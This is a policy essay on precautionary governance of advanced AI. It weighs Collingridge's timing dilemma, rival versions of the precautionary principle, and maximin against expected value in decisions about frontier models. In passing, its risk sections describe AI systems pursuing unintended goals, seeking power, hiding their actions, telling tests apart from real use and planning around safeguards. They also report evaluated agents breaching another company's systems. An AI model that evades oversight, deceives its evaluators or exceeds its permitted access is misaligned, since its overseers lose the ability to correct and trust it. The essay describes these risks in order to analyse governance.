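# Precautionary governance of advanced AI and the case for dedicated oversight bodies

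## Advanced AI, catastrophic risk and the problem of timing

Precautionary governance of advanced AI means putting safeguards on the most capable AI systems before anyone has proved they will cause serious harm. Supporters think some possible harms are too large to learn about through experience. Critics reply that rules made on thin evidence may do nothing useful or cost a great deal, and tend to remain in force. Many supporters also want permanent bodies to monitor, test or regulate these systems. Much of the argument predates AI and developed around hazards such as asbestos, nuclear power and genetic engineering.

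### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many things, such as write software, summarise research and operate a computer. Engineers do not write the rules that such a model follows, but train it using deep learning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The model processes huge amounts of data, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") between simple processing units arranged in layers. The result is a very large set of numbers that no person chose and that researchers still understand poorly. Developers therefore find out much of what a model can do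 by testing it once it exists.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same review's estimate, so few companies do it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known frontier developers in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are prominent in China.

A law needs a more precise threshold than "most capable". The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is useful because developers can estimate the number before training starts, but computing power is only a proxy for capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computation when a model is used, and California's count excludes the latter.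 The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead uses a definition based on capability, with no fixed threshold and room for the agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that developers build on top of models. This definition tracks the danger better but is much harder for outsiders to check.

### How such models might cause catastrophe

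The most familiar worry is misuse. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. Because one malicious group is enough to cause a catastrophe, the danger grows with the number of people capable of it. The paper also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

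Those were only designs on a computer, and somebody would still have to make the substances. The risk depends mainly on how far that difficulty holds attackers back, which Bengio and colleagues call difficult to assess. Several companies nonetheless added safeguards to the models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice build a weapon. The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same tools, and nobody knows whether they or the attackers gain more.

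People could lose control of an AI system even if nobody misuses it. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a capable system may end up pursuing the stand-in or some other goal that nobody intended. Hendrycks and colleagues add that gaining power or hiding its actions can be useful to such a system whatever its goal. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, announced its findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the system must be outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A failure that engineers repair in a week could therefore count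 as loss of control under the panel's definition but not under the stricter one.

The two groups also had different evidence. Bengio and colleagues, who used work published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, as they defined it. The UN panel reported in September 2026, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of the company Hugging Face. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the earlier review, said that three conditions had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

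Gradual erosion of human influence is the least dramatic possibility and the hardest to legislate for. Competing companies and armies have a reason to hand decisions to AI once their rivals do, and each step may look sensible. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this could end in dependence on AI systems and eventually in the displacement of humanity. The direct evidence so far is modest. Bengio and colleagues found early signs that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its output without enough scrutiny, but this is much less serious than losing the ability to govern. The competitive pressure is easier to believe in, but how much it would change a society is a matter of theory.

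"Catastrophic" covers an enormous range of harm. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. This definition excludes gradual erosion, which has no single incident. An existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction or, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a permanent dystopia. Extinction would affect about eight orders of magnitude more people than an incident with 50 casualties, so an argument that justifies drastic action to prevent extinction may well not justify it for the smaller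 incident.

### What "long-term" used to mean

Until recently, people who worried about such outcomes were labelled "long-term". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* described two seemingly separate communities of researchers, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. The near-term camp saw the distant dangers as a distraction, while some in the long-term camp thought their own problems were far more important than any others. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

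Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects on society are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. This confusion affected a debate about AI risk. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its arriving soon.

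Some experts now expect catastrophic risks from advanced AI to arise soon. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would be in charge on Earth and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the lectures' host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, was similarly alarmed about timing. Other researchers expect a longer wait, and one lecture cannot settle the date. But it does show that Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions can vary separately, because the danger Christiano describes is extreme, uncertain and permanent in its effects, but also close. "Long-term" describes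 the consequences of such an event but no longer its date, so a government cannot treat the label as a reason to leave the matter to its successors.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Whether to act early on a hazard depends on what is unknown about it. In a 2001 study of hazards that governments had tackled too late, the European Environment Agency distinguished between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as when they bet on a fair die. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Someone buying a used car from a stranger knows that the gearbox may fail and roughly what that would cost, but has no good estimate of how likely it is. Under ignorance, people do not know that an important outcome is possible. A family that bought a refrigerator in 1950 could not have considered the damage its coolant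 might do to the ozone layer, because the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland only worked out the mechanism in the 1970s.

Advanced AI presents risk, uncertainty and ignorance, in very unequal amounts. Developers can measure how often a model gives a harmful answer in a given test, which is ordinary risk. Engineered pandemics and loss of control are best described as uncertainty, because researchers can describe the outcome but have no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Testing is of limited help. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, and they note that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. There is also some ignorance, since new capabilities sometimes appear that nobody predicted.

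In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief, which anyone can state by asking at what odds they would bet. Experts do publish such estimates for catastrophic AI risk, but careful people looking at the same evidence arrive at very different figures, and a legislature has no agreed method for choosing among them. The UN panel's position on loss of control seems right. It did not predict a severe case, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

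### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better evidence before controlling a technology often fails, for reasons the British historian of science David Collingridge explained. Collingridge (1980) argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time those effects are clear, the technology is too deeply embedded in society and the economy to be easily controlled.

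*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, explains that both halves of the timing problem arise from the technology's use. A young technology can still take many forms, but its effects only show once people have deployed it, scaled it up and arranged their lives around it. That same process creates companies, workers and customers with an interest in keeping it as it is.

The central difficulty is timing, which depends on two dates. Let K be the date by which the evidence is good enough to choose the right safeguard, and C the last date on which a government could impose it without an unacceptable burden. If K comes before C, the government can wait for proof and then act. Otherwise, it has to impose any effective safeguard before it has that proof. Most of the problem is that nobody knows either date in advance.

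Car exhaust was a mild case of the timing problem. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before regulating them, and the controls largely caught up. According to the article, regulating afterwards only counts as a success where the environment can tolerate the damage and nothing collapses suddenly or permanently.

Collingridge's dilemma has exceptions. Civil aviation and nuclear power are safer than many people expected in the 1970s, even though engineers could not calculate every path to disaster. The article credits backup layers of protection, a fairly small number of facilities with competent operators, and wide agreement that the danger was real. Scientific research has also been relatively easy to restrain. In the 1970s, biologists accepted a moratorium on early recombinant DNA experiments while experts assessed them, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No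 catastrophe followed, but the outcome alone cannot show whether that was due to good management or luck.

Frontier AI shares one advantage with aviation and nuclear power, since its training takes place in a few expensive and conspicuous facilities. In other ways it looks more like the hard cases. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the most difficult risks to manage, a description that closely fits general-purpose models. AI has also become entrenched quickly. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, with hundreds of billions of dollars committed to data centres. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards, so for misuse of such a model, C may be the day of release.

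AI may also become hard to control because it might learn to evade safeguards, a problem Collingridge did not consider. The UN panel leaves open whether safeguards designed today will still work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them. If they do not, both the technology itself and the interests that have grown up around it will make late action difficult.

None of this shows that acting earlier is always better. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which waiting can leave society exposed and acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Regulations acquire supporters who have an interest in keeping them. Collingridge advised putting less effort into forecasting and more into making decisions that people can later correct or reverse. Such decisions make C later, while testing and research make K earlier.

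### Precaution, prevention and reaction

A government can act on a danger when it is suspected but unproven (precaution), when it is known (prevention), or after it has caused harm (reaction). Asbestos has passed through all three stages. According to the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), acting against asbestos in the 1930s would have been precaution, but by the 1990s it was prevention. For some people, reaction came later still. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* opens with the family of a British surgeon who died at 47 of a cancer caused by asbestos dust in the tunnels beneath a London hospital. The family received £1.15 million in compensation in 2000.

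The line between suspecting a harm and knowing about it is less clear than the dates suggest. Gee and Greenberg quote Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that "opportunities for discovery and prevention of asbestos disease were badly missed". Officials may disagree by years about when a suspicion became an established fact, and an industry under threat has an incentive to favour the later date. Terms also vary. The European Environment Agency uses "precautionary prevention" for action under uncertainty and "precaution" for action under ignorance, but most writers on AI use "precaution" for both. The agency's first lesson from its case studies was that governments should respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk.

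The right mixture of precaution, prevention and reaction for AI depends on the harm. AI-assisted fraud is already common and well documented, so measures against it count as prevention, and victims can sometimes get their money back. After an engineered pandemic, governments could still compensate survivors and apply lessons, but a great many people might have died. Reaction is impossible after extinction and would achieve little after a permanent loss of control, so for existential risks the choice is between taking precautions and hoping that proof of the danger arrives in time to act on it.

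That still leaves open when precaution is justified, since almost any new technology could conceivably do terrible harm and nobody proposes to stop them all. It also leaves open who should carry it out, whether the developers themselves, existing regulators or a dedicated body. The remaining question is how much we lose through precaution, since safeguards delay or prevent some medicines, discoveries and growth even if the danger never comes.

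## What the precautionary principle says, and whether it contradicts itself

The precautionary principle, the best-known guide to when governments should take precautions, is a family of rules about acting against serious threats before scientists have established that the threats are real. A government could comply with some of these rules by doing nothing, while others, taken literally, would stop almost any new technology. Critics argue that every version is either too weak to matter or so strong that it contradicts itself.

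### Where the wording came from

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which German lawmakers used in the 1970s to restrict substances they suspected of damaging the environment. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version of the principle in 1979, when he argued that people should pay "greater heed" to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, complain that Jonas never specified how much more heed people should pay to prophecies of doom.

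International agreements took up the idea in the 1980s, often for pollution at sea. Parliament of Australia's *Selected Statements of the Precautionary Principle/Approach* (1999) collects their wordings, and small differences in wording matter a great deal. In 1987, North Sea countries agreed to cut emissions of persistent, toxic substances, especially where they had "reason to assume" that damage was likely, even if nobody could prove the cause. Their 1990 declaration dropped "reason to assume" and covered "potentially damaging impacts" in general. A 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic restored a threshold of evidence by requiring "reasonable grounds for concern". The Treaty on European Union, signed the same year, based the bloc's environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it.

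### The three parts of every version

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same structure in all these formulations. Each has a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence there must be for it) and a remedy. The economist Alan Randall put this as a formula: if the evidence for a threat is stronger than E and the threat is more serious than T, the remedy should be stronger than R. Most disputes about the principle are about where to set E, T and R.

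Three declarations from the 1990s specify the parts of the principle very differently. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. The Seas at Risk declaration came from a 1994 conference in Copenhagen on the condition of Europe's seas. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* in 1998, at a meeting in Wisconsin that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened to define the principle.

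| Declaration | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Scientists are not fully certain | Governments may not use that uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures |
| Seas at Risk (1994) | A worst case that is serious enough | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |
| Wingspread (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects remain unproven | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |

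Rio is the standard example of a weak version. It allows governments to act without proof but does not require them to. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone could take no precautions and still comply with it, as long as they gave a reason other than scientific uncertainty, such as cost.

Strong versions of the principle require action. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) traces them to the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities "should not proceed" when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. No frontier model could meet that standard today. Sunstein also counts the Wingspread Statement as strong, because it covers even harms that are neither serious nor irreversible and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

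Wingspread is strong in only some respects, however. It requires "precautionary measures" without specifying them. Turner and Hartzell note that these could mean abandoning the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it. The wording also doesn't specify who must act or pay. An AI company might argue that it had complied by printing a warning. The Seas at Risk declaration prescribes a far more drastic remedy, but only for activities with a grave worst case.

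### Choosing, weighing evidence and deciding how to decide

People also use the principle for three different purposes, and the Wingspread statement includes all of them. The statement's demand for precautionary measures is a rule of choice, meant to help a decision-maker pick an option. For AI, such a rule might forbid the release of any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon.

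Its sentence on the burden of proof is one of a group of rules about what to assume while the evidence is incomplete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two kinds of antivirus software, one that flags some harmless programs and one that misses some malicious ones. Scientists usually guard against false alarms, because a false finding misleads later research, but a regulator may reasonably worry more about missed dangers. Toxicologists already work this way when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals, usually by 100. They need not believe people are 100 times more sensitive, and they can replace the number when they have better data.

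According to the encyclopedia, a reversed burden of proof only requires a company to meet a stated standard, so critics are mistaken when they object that it requires proof of absolute safety, which nobody can provide. The reversal also gives the company a reason to study its product, whereas a company that may sell its product until somebody proves harm might prefer not to investigate. This matters especially for frontier AI, because developers have much better access to their own models than outsiders do.

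Finally, Wingspread contains a rule of procedure under which decision-makers must decide openly, include the people who might be affected, and examine the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing. Rio can also be read as procedural, since it excludes one kind of argument without determining the decision.

The objection that the precautionary principle contradicts itself applies when the principle is used as a rule for choosing between options. A requirement to consult the public or to test a product before selling it may be expensive or slow, but it does not forbid every option.

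### Is the weak version trivial?

Critics argue that weak versions of the precautionary principle are true but trivial, because no reasonable person insists on certainty before taking precautions. Sunstein accepts the weak version, since people buckle their seat belts and buy smoke alarms without knowing they will crash or have a fire. Critics argue that strong versions have real consequences but forbid everything, including the precautions they call for.

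Governments have often delayed regulation partly because they lacked conclusive proof of harm, as happened with asbestos. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel therefore treats the weak version of the principle as a restriction on how governments may decide. Under this restriction, which he calls the "meta-precautionary principle", they should avoid any decision method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse.

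Cost–benefit analysis can be such a method. It multiplies each gain and loss by its probability and selects the option with the best total, so it needs probability estimates. In 1981, President Reagan ordered US agencies to conduct a cost–benefit analysis of new federal regulations before approving them. If a government applied that requirement strictly to a danger whose probability nobody could estimate, no regulation of that danger could pass. Under the weak version, the government should change the requirement, so the weak version is not trivial, although it does not identify which regulation to adopt.

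### Why strong versions forbid their own remedies

Sunstein mainly attacks a principle that calls for regulating any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. In his version, the danger must still meet a minimum standard of scientific plausibility. He objects that regulations also carry plausible risks, so the principle condemns them along with the activities they restrict.

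One of Sunstein's examples is a proposal to lower the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Keeping the old limit might, in the worst case, cause more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending on this scale could also cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. On the most pessimistic figure, the new limit could cause almost 30 deaths a year. It might also lead people to switch from the public supply to private wells containing more arsenic. A rule against every plausible threat to life would therefore forbid both limits.

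Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates. His argument needs them only to be plausible, since the strong version of the principle requires no more than that. Other precautions do harm by withholding something useful. Long drug trials, for example, protect patients from dangerous medicines but keep good ones from people who need them. Precautions can also replace one danger with another, since a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal.

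Sunstein thinks the strong version seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and dramatic hazards come to mind more easily than familiar ones. A disaster caused by a new technology would be widely reported, but few people would hear about a patient who died because a drug had not been invented yet.

The encyclopedia calls Sunstein's target a straw man, since most formulations cover only severe dangers and the harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This is only partly fair, because Wingspread, one of the most widely quoted versions, has no severity threshold. But the point about unequal harms is good. If the new arsenic limit saved 100 lives and its cost led to four deaths, as the most favourable of Sunstein's figures imply, choosing it would be easy. The strong version gives no way to choose because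 it only tests each option against a threshold, without comparing the options.

Manson's objection requires only that a precaution could conceivably cause a catastrophe, not that it has actual side effects. He considers a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution. Such a principle would support any precaution and its opposite. As Turner and Hartzell explain, it resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. Critics reply that God might instead punish people who believe out of self-interest. Similarly, anyone who wants to ban advanced AI because it might destroy humanity must allow that the ban might do so too, perhaps by preventing the invention of an AI system that would have stopped a plague.

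Requiring some scientific evidence for a threat largely answers Manson's objection, because most imagined catastrophes have none, but it does not answer Sunstein's, because his examples already meet a standard of plausibility. Defenders cannot keep raising the standard either, because, as Turner and Hartzell point out, a principle that applied only to well-established dangers would no longer cover the uncertain ones it was meant for.

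### A medical model that nobody may release or withhold

Suppose a company has trained a model that excels at designing drugs, and a government must decide whether to allow its release. The government follows a strong rule that forbids any step with a scientifically plausible threat of mass death. The rule forbids releasing the model, because the knowledge it uses to design medicines might help somebody design a pathogen, and the company's tests cannot rule this out. But the rule also forbids blocking the release, because if the model would speed up research into cancer and infections, a long delay could lead to a great many deaths. It even forbids restricting the model to approved laboratories, since a thief might copy it and fewer researchers would find fewer treatments.

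The natural defence is that withholding a medicine is different from causing a death, and that the duty not to harm people outweighs the duty to help them. Steel rejects this defence for regulations, because a government that enacts a ban is acting and is responsible for the results. The defence is more plausible if the company itself decides to keep the model private, because nobody has used force to stop anyone.

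Another defence applies the principle only to the danger at hand. The philosopher Per Sandin argues, for example, that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection is taking a precaution, even though heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel replies that a sensible policy on antibiotics has to consider resistance. Similarly, officials who considered only the medical model's biological weapons risk would avoid the contradiction by ignoring the patients.

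### Steel's test for a precaution

Steel accepts that a precaution can do serious harm, so his version of the principle requires proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly precautions among those that are consistent. He illustrates consistency with the 2003 US invasion of Iraq, which precaution could not justify if no version of the principle could consistently recommend it.

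To apply this, a government sets a safety target and then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule does not also prohibit the remedy it requires. For the medical model, the target might be to prevent any single event that kills a million people. Bare possibility would be too low a standard, because critics could always imagine a plague that only an unrestricted model would have stopped. The government could instead require a known mechanism and supporting test results. Evidence that the model gives novices substantial help with pathogens could meet that standard, but the imagined plague would not. Allowing only approved laboratories to use the model would then be consistent. A total ban might also be consistent, but it would delay more treatments, so approved access is more efficient if it is secure enough to meet the target.

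The result depends heavily on the words "single event". Delayed treatments could also kill a million people, but gradually and in hospitals all over the world. If the target covered a million deaths of any kind, the total ban might fail the test, and a patients' group could reasonably ask why the target doesn't cover them. Manson makes a similar complaint in his review of Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Steel regards climate change as potentially catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people, but denies that an effective carbon tax would be an economic catastrophe, since the tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1–3.5% by 2050. Manson asks what makes something a catastrophe, and how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy.

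Under Steel's test, a government must state which harms count and then apply the same standard to its own policy. The test does not settle which harms should count, so people with different values will still choose different targets. Cost–benefit analysis has the same difficulty when analysts put a price on a life.

Manson also worries about counting a danger several times, because Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists assess a technology, which decision methods governments allow and which rule the regulator applies. If an AI evaluator assumed the worst about a model's abilities, and a regulator then applied an especially cautious threshold, the model would face two safety margins when officials might have intended one. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting a best estimate and stating any safety margin separately, so that the regulator knows how much caution the evaluator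 has already applied.

### A formal proof and its flaws

The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a different objection in 2006, trying to prove that the principle, as a rule of choice, conflicts with other requirements of rational decision-making. His proof uses a deliberately modest version of the principle: if two acts could lead to equally terrible outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, one should choose the other, provided that the chances are not negligible.

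Peterson combined this modest version with three conditions. First, a person must be able to rank all the available acts without circular preferences. Second, they must not prefer an act to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens. Third, if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, there must be some reduction in the chance of a terrible outcome that would exactly compensate. He proved that the modest version and the three conditions cannot all be true, and concluded that the precautionary principle was the source of the inconsistency.

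Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of Peterson's argument but rejects its premises. The condition about trade-offs assumes that ordinary gains and terrible losses can be exchanged at some rate. But the idea behind the principle, as Peterson himself describes it, is that no benefit makes up for certain outcomes, and anyone who holds that view will reject the condition. Peterson also assumes that the decision-maker can list every possible outcome. Many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can do this, as with the refrigerator coolants that damaged the ozone layer.

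Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's version considers only the most likely terrible outcome of each act. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can use one of two methods. He gives no exact probabilities, but suppose the first method kills the team in five scenarios, each with a probability of about 10%, and the second kills them in one scenario with a probability of 20%. Under Peterson's rule, the first method is better because 10% is less than 20%, even though its total risk of killing the team is about 50%. No cautious person would choose it, so Peterson has refuted a rule that defenders of precaution have no reason to hold.

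This is a good answer to Peterson, but Boyer-Kassem says that he has not shown the principle to be coherent, and only conjectures that a better formulation would be. His reply also does not answer Sunstein's argument. Refusing to exchange lives for ordinary benefits does not help the government decide about the medical model, because people may die whichever option it chooses.

### Whether precaution has a core

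Some philosophers doubt that there is a single precautionary principle to defend. Stephen Gardiner proposed a core version based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *There is no core to precaution* disputes that there is such a core, using the example of navigation, where precaution consists of several separate practices suited to different stages of a journey. A ship's captain might study the charts before leaving, post a lookout in fog and carry lifeboats in case the ship sinks, and it makes little sense to call any one of these the strong version of precaution.

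Steel objects that all these practices must share something that makes them precautionary. Otherwise, a treaty that requires "the precautionary principle" requires nothing in particular. His three-part structure gives them a common form, but the form alone leaves almost everything undecided. Turner and Hartzell go further and conclude that nobody can make the principle precise without making it implausible. This is too pessimistic, because they were looking for one formulation that would work everywhere. A rule for one hazard, with its own threshold and remedy, can be precise and plausible. A good argument for testing AI models before release therefore does not automatically support a pause in training them, even if people defend both as precautionary.

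### The versions that survive

The catastrophe principle fails, and so does any rule that forbids every activity with a plausible risk. The Seas at Risk declaration works only where the worst outcome of the activity is grave and the worst outcome of stopping it is not. That may be true of dumping a toxic chemical at sea when a harmless substitute exists, but it is doubtful for the medical model.

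The weak version of the principle in the Rio Declaration does not contradict itself. Under it, a government may not refuse to regulate frontier models merely because nobody has proved that they will cause a catastrophe. It may still refuse because a proposed law would cost too much or would not work, but it must argue that this is the case.

A reversed burden of proof can also be defended, provided that the law states what developers have to show. For example, it could require them to show that specified safeguards withstand a specified kind of attack. Requiring developers to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, without setting a standard, would amount to a ban, because pre-release tests cannot cover everything that users will do with it.

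In Steel's proportionate form, the principle can serve as a decision rule without contradicting itself. A legislature using it would have to name the harm it wanted to prevent, decide how much evidence of harm should trigger action, and check whether the evidence that its remedy would cause harm met the same threshold. This would often favour limited measures, such as security requirements or requiring approval for access, over a general ban.

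The precautionary principle could still justify a drastic measure. If the harm is human extinction, and the evidence for the danger meets the chosen standard, any resulting delay to new medicines does not count against a long halt in training more powerful models, because the delay, however terrible, would not cause extinction. Opponents of the halt would need evidence meeting the same standard that the halt could itself lead to extinction, perhaps by allowing a less careful developer to build such a model first. Otherwise, they would have to show that a less burdensome measure would protect people equally well.

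## Planning for the worst case when probabilities are missing

A legislature that has identified the harm it fears must still choose between options. It can use cost–benefit analysis to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. It can instead use maximin, which requires no probabilities, to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

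### Two rules, one decision

Suppose a government can either let companies proceed with a much more powerful generation of AI or restrict them. The AI will turn out to be dangerous or safe. These invented numbers measure how good or bad each result would be, with zero meaning no change:

| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1000 | +100 |
| Restrict | −10 | +20 |

Let p be the probability that the AI is dangerous. The expected value of proceeding is −1000p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 1100p. The expected value of restricting is −10p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 30p. Restricting has the higher expected value when p is greater than 80/1070, or about 7.5%. At a 5% chance of danger, the expected value is 45 for proceeding and 18.5 for restricting. At 10%, it is −10 for proceeding and 17 for restricting.

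Maximin favors restriction at any probability of danger, because the worst outcome is −10 with restriction and −1000 without it. This is convenient for a government whose advisers put the danger anywhere between 1% and 20%, since maximizing expected value leads to opposite choices at those two extremes. But maximin also ignores the payoffs in the right-hand column, so it would still favor restriction if safe AI were worth 100,000 instead of 100.

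### When a reckless rival might take the lead

Now suppose that restraint lets a less cautious rival take the lead, so that restricting yields −1200 if the AI is dangerous. Proceeding is now the maximin choice, because its worst result is only −1000. With these numbers, proceeding also has the higher expected value at every probability of danger, since it gives the better result whether the AI is dangerous or safe.

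The two rules disagree again if the rival only might take the lead. With a 5% chance of that, restricting now scores −69.5 on average if the AI is dangerous, and the expected-value threshold for restriction rises only from 7.5% to about 7.9%. The same 5% chance changes maximin's recommendation from restricting to proceeding, because −1200 is still a possible result of restricting.

Maximin therefore does not reliably support either side. Someone who wants a halt can cite the possibility that a domestic company causes extinction, and an opponent can cite the same possibility for a foreign company. Extinction is equally bad whoever causes it, so maximin would then rate halting and not halting as tied, even if the foreign company were ten times as likely to cause it. The figure of −1200 makes sense only if the domestic disaster would fall short of extinction.

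Companies might well race recklessly to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this competition and find that, above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The model also gives some reason to think that governments can change the payoffs, since consolidating the industry, regulating its resources or giving firms ways to commit to caution can improve welfare in some environments. A government that treats a competitor's behaviour as fixed may therefore rule out the best option, which is to restrain both competitors.

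### Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. Anyone who always followed it would refuse to cross a road to collect a prize, because the worst result of crossing is death. The philosopher John Rawls accepted this, but argued in 1971 that the rule was rational for people choosing the principles of a just society without knowing what their position in it would be. Stephen Gardiner built his core precautionary principle on Rawls's argument. Under this principle, decision-makers should use maximin when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and could face outcomes they cannot accept. They should also consider only outcomes that are realistically possible.

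Advanced AI largely meets the condition that probabilities are missing, at least for engineered pandemics and loss of control. Extinction easily meets the requirement that outcomes be unacceptable. That requirement is harder to meet for an incident that only just qualifies as catastrophic under California's law, since societies tolerate larger losses from road accidents. Whether a takeover counts as a realistic possibility depends on how much evidence one demands.

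The hardest condition to meet is that the government must care little about gains above the minimum it can guarantee. Supporters of AI expect it to cure diseases and make people much richer, and a government can hardly say that it cares little about either. It must also be able to guarantee that minimum, which it cannot do if a rival can cause the same disaster.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) make a similar complaint about the use of Rawls's argument in climate ethics in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*. Rawls could stipulate two well-defined options and a single decision-maker because he was describing a thought experiment. In climate policy, nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like. An ambitious government may also lose office to one that abandons the effort, or see its polluting industries move abroad. The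 precaution is expensive and carries serious risks of its own.

This objection is weaker against modest precautions. "Restricting AI" could mean anything from a month of security testing to a decade without larger models. Little is lost in a month's delay, so Gardiner's principle may well support it. The principle supports a decade-long halt on larger models only if the benefits lost in that time matter little compared with what people already have, which depends partly on how much extra wealth benefits people who are already well off.

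### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models this trade-off. In the model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, compared with the 2% typical of the United States over the past 150 years, but each year of use carries some chance, δ, of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run the AI. If everyone survives, they keep the higher consumption permanently.

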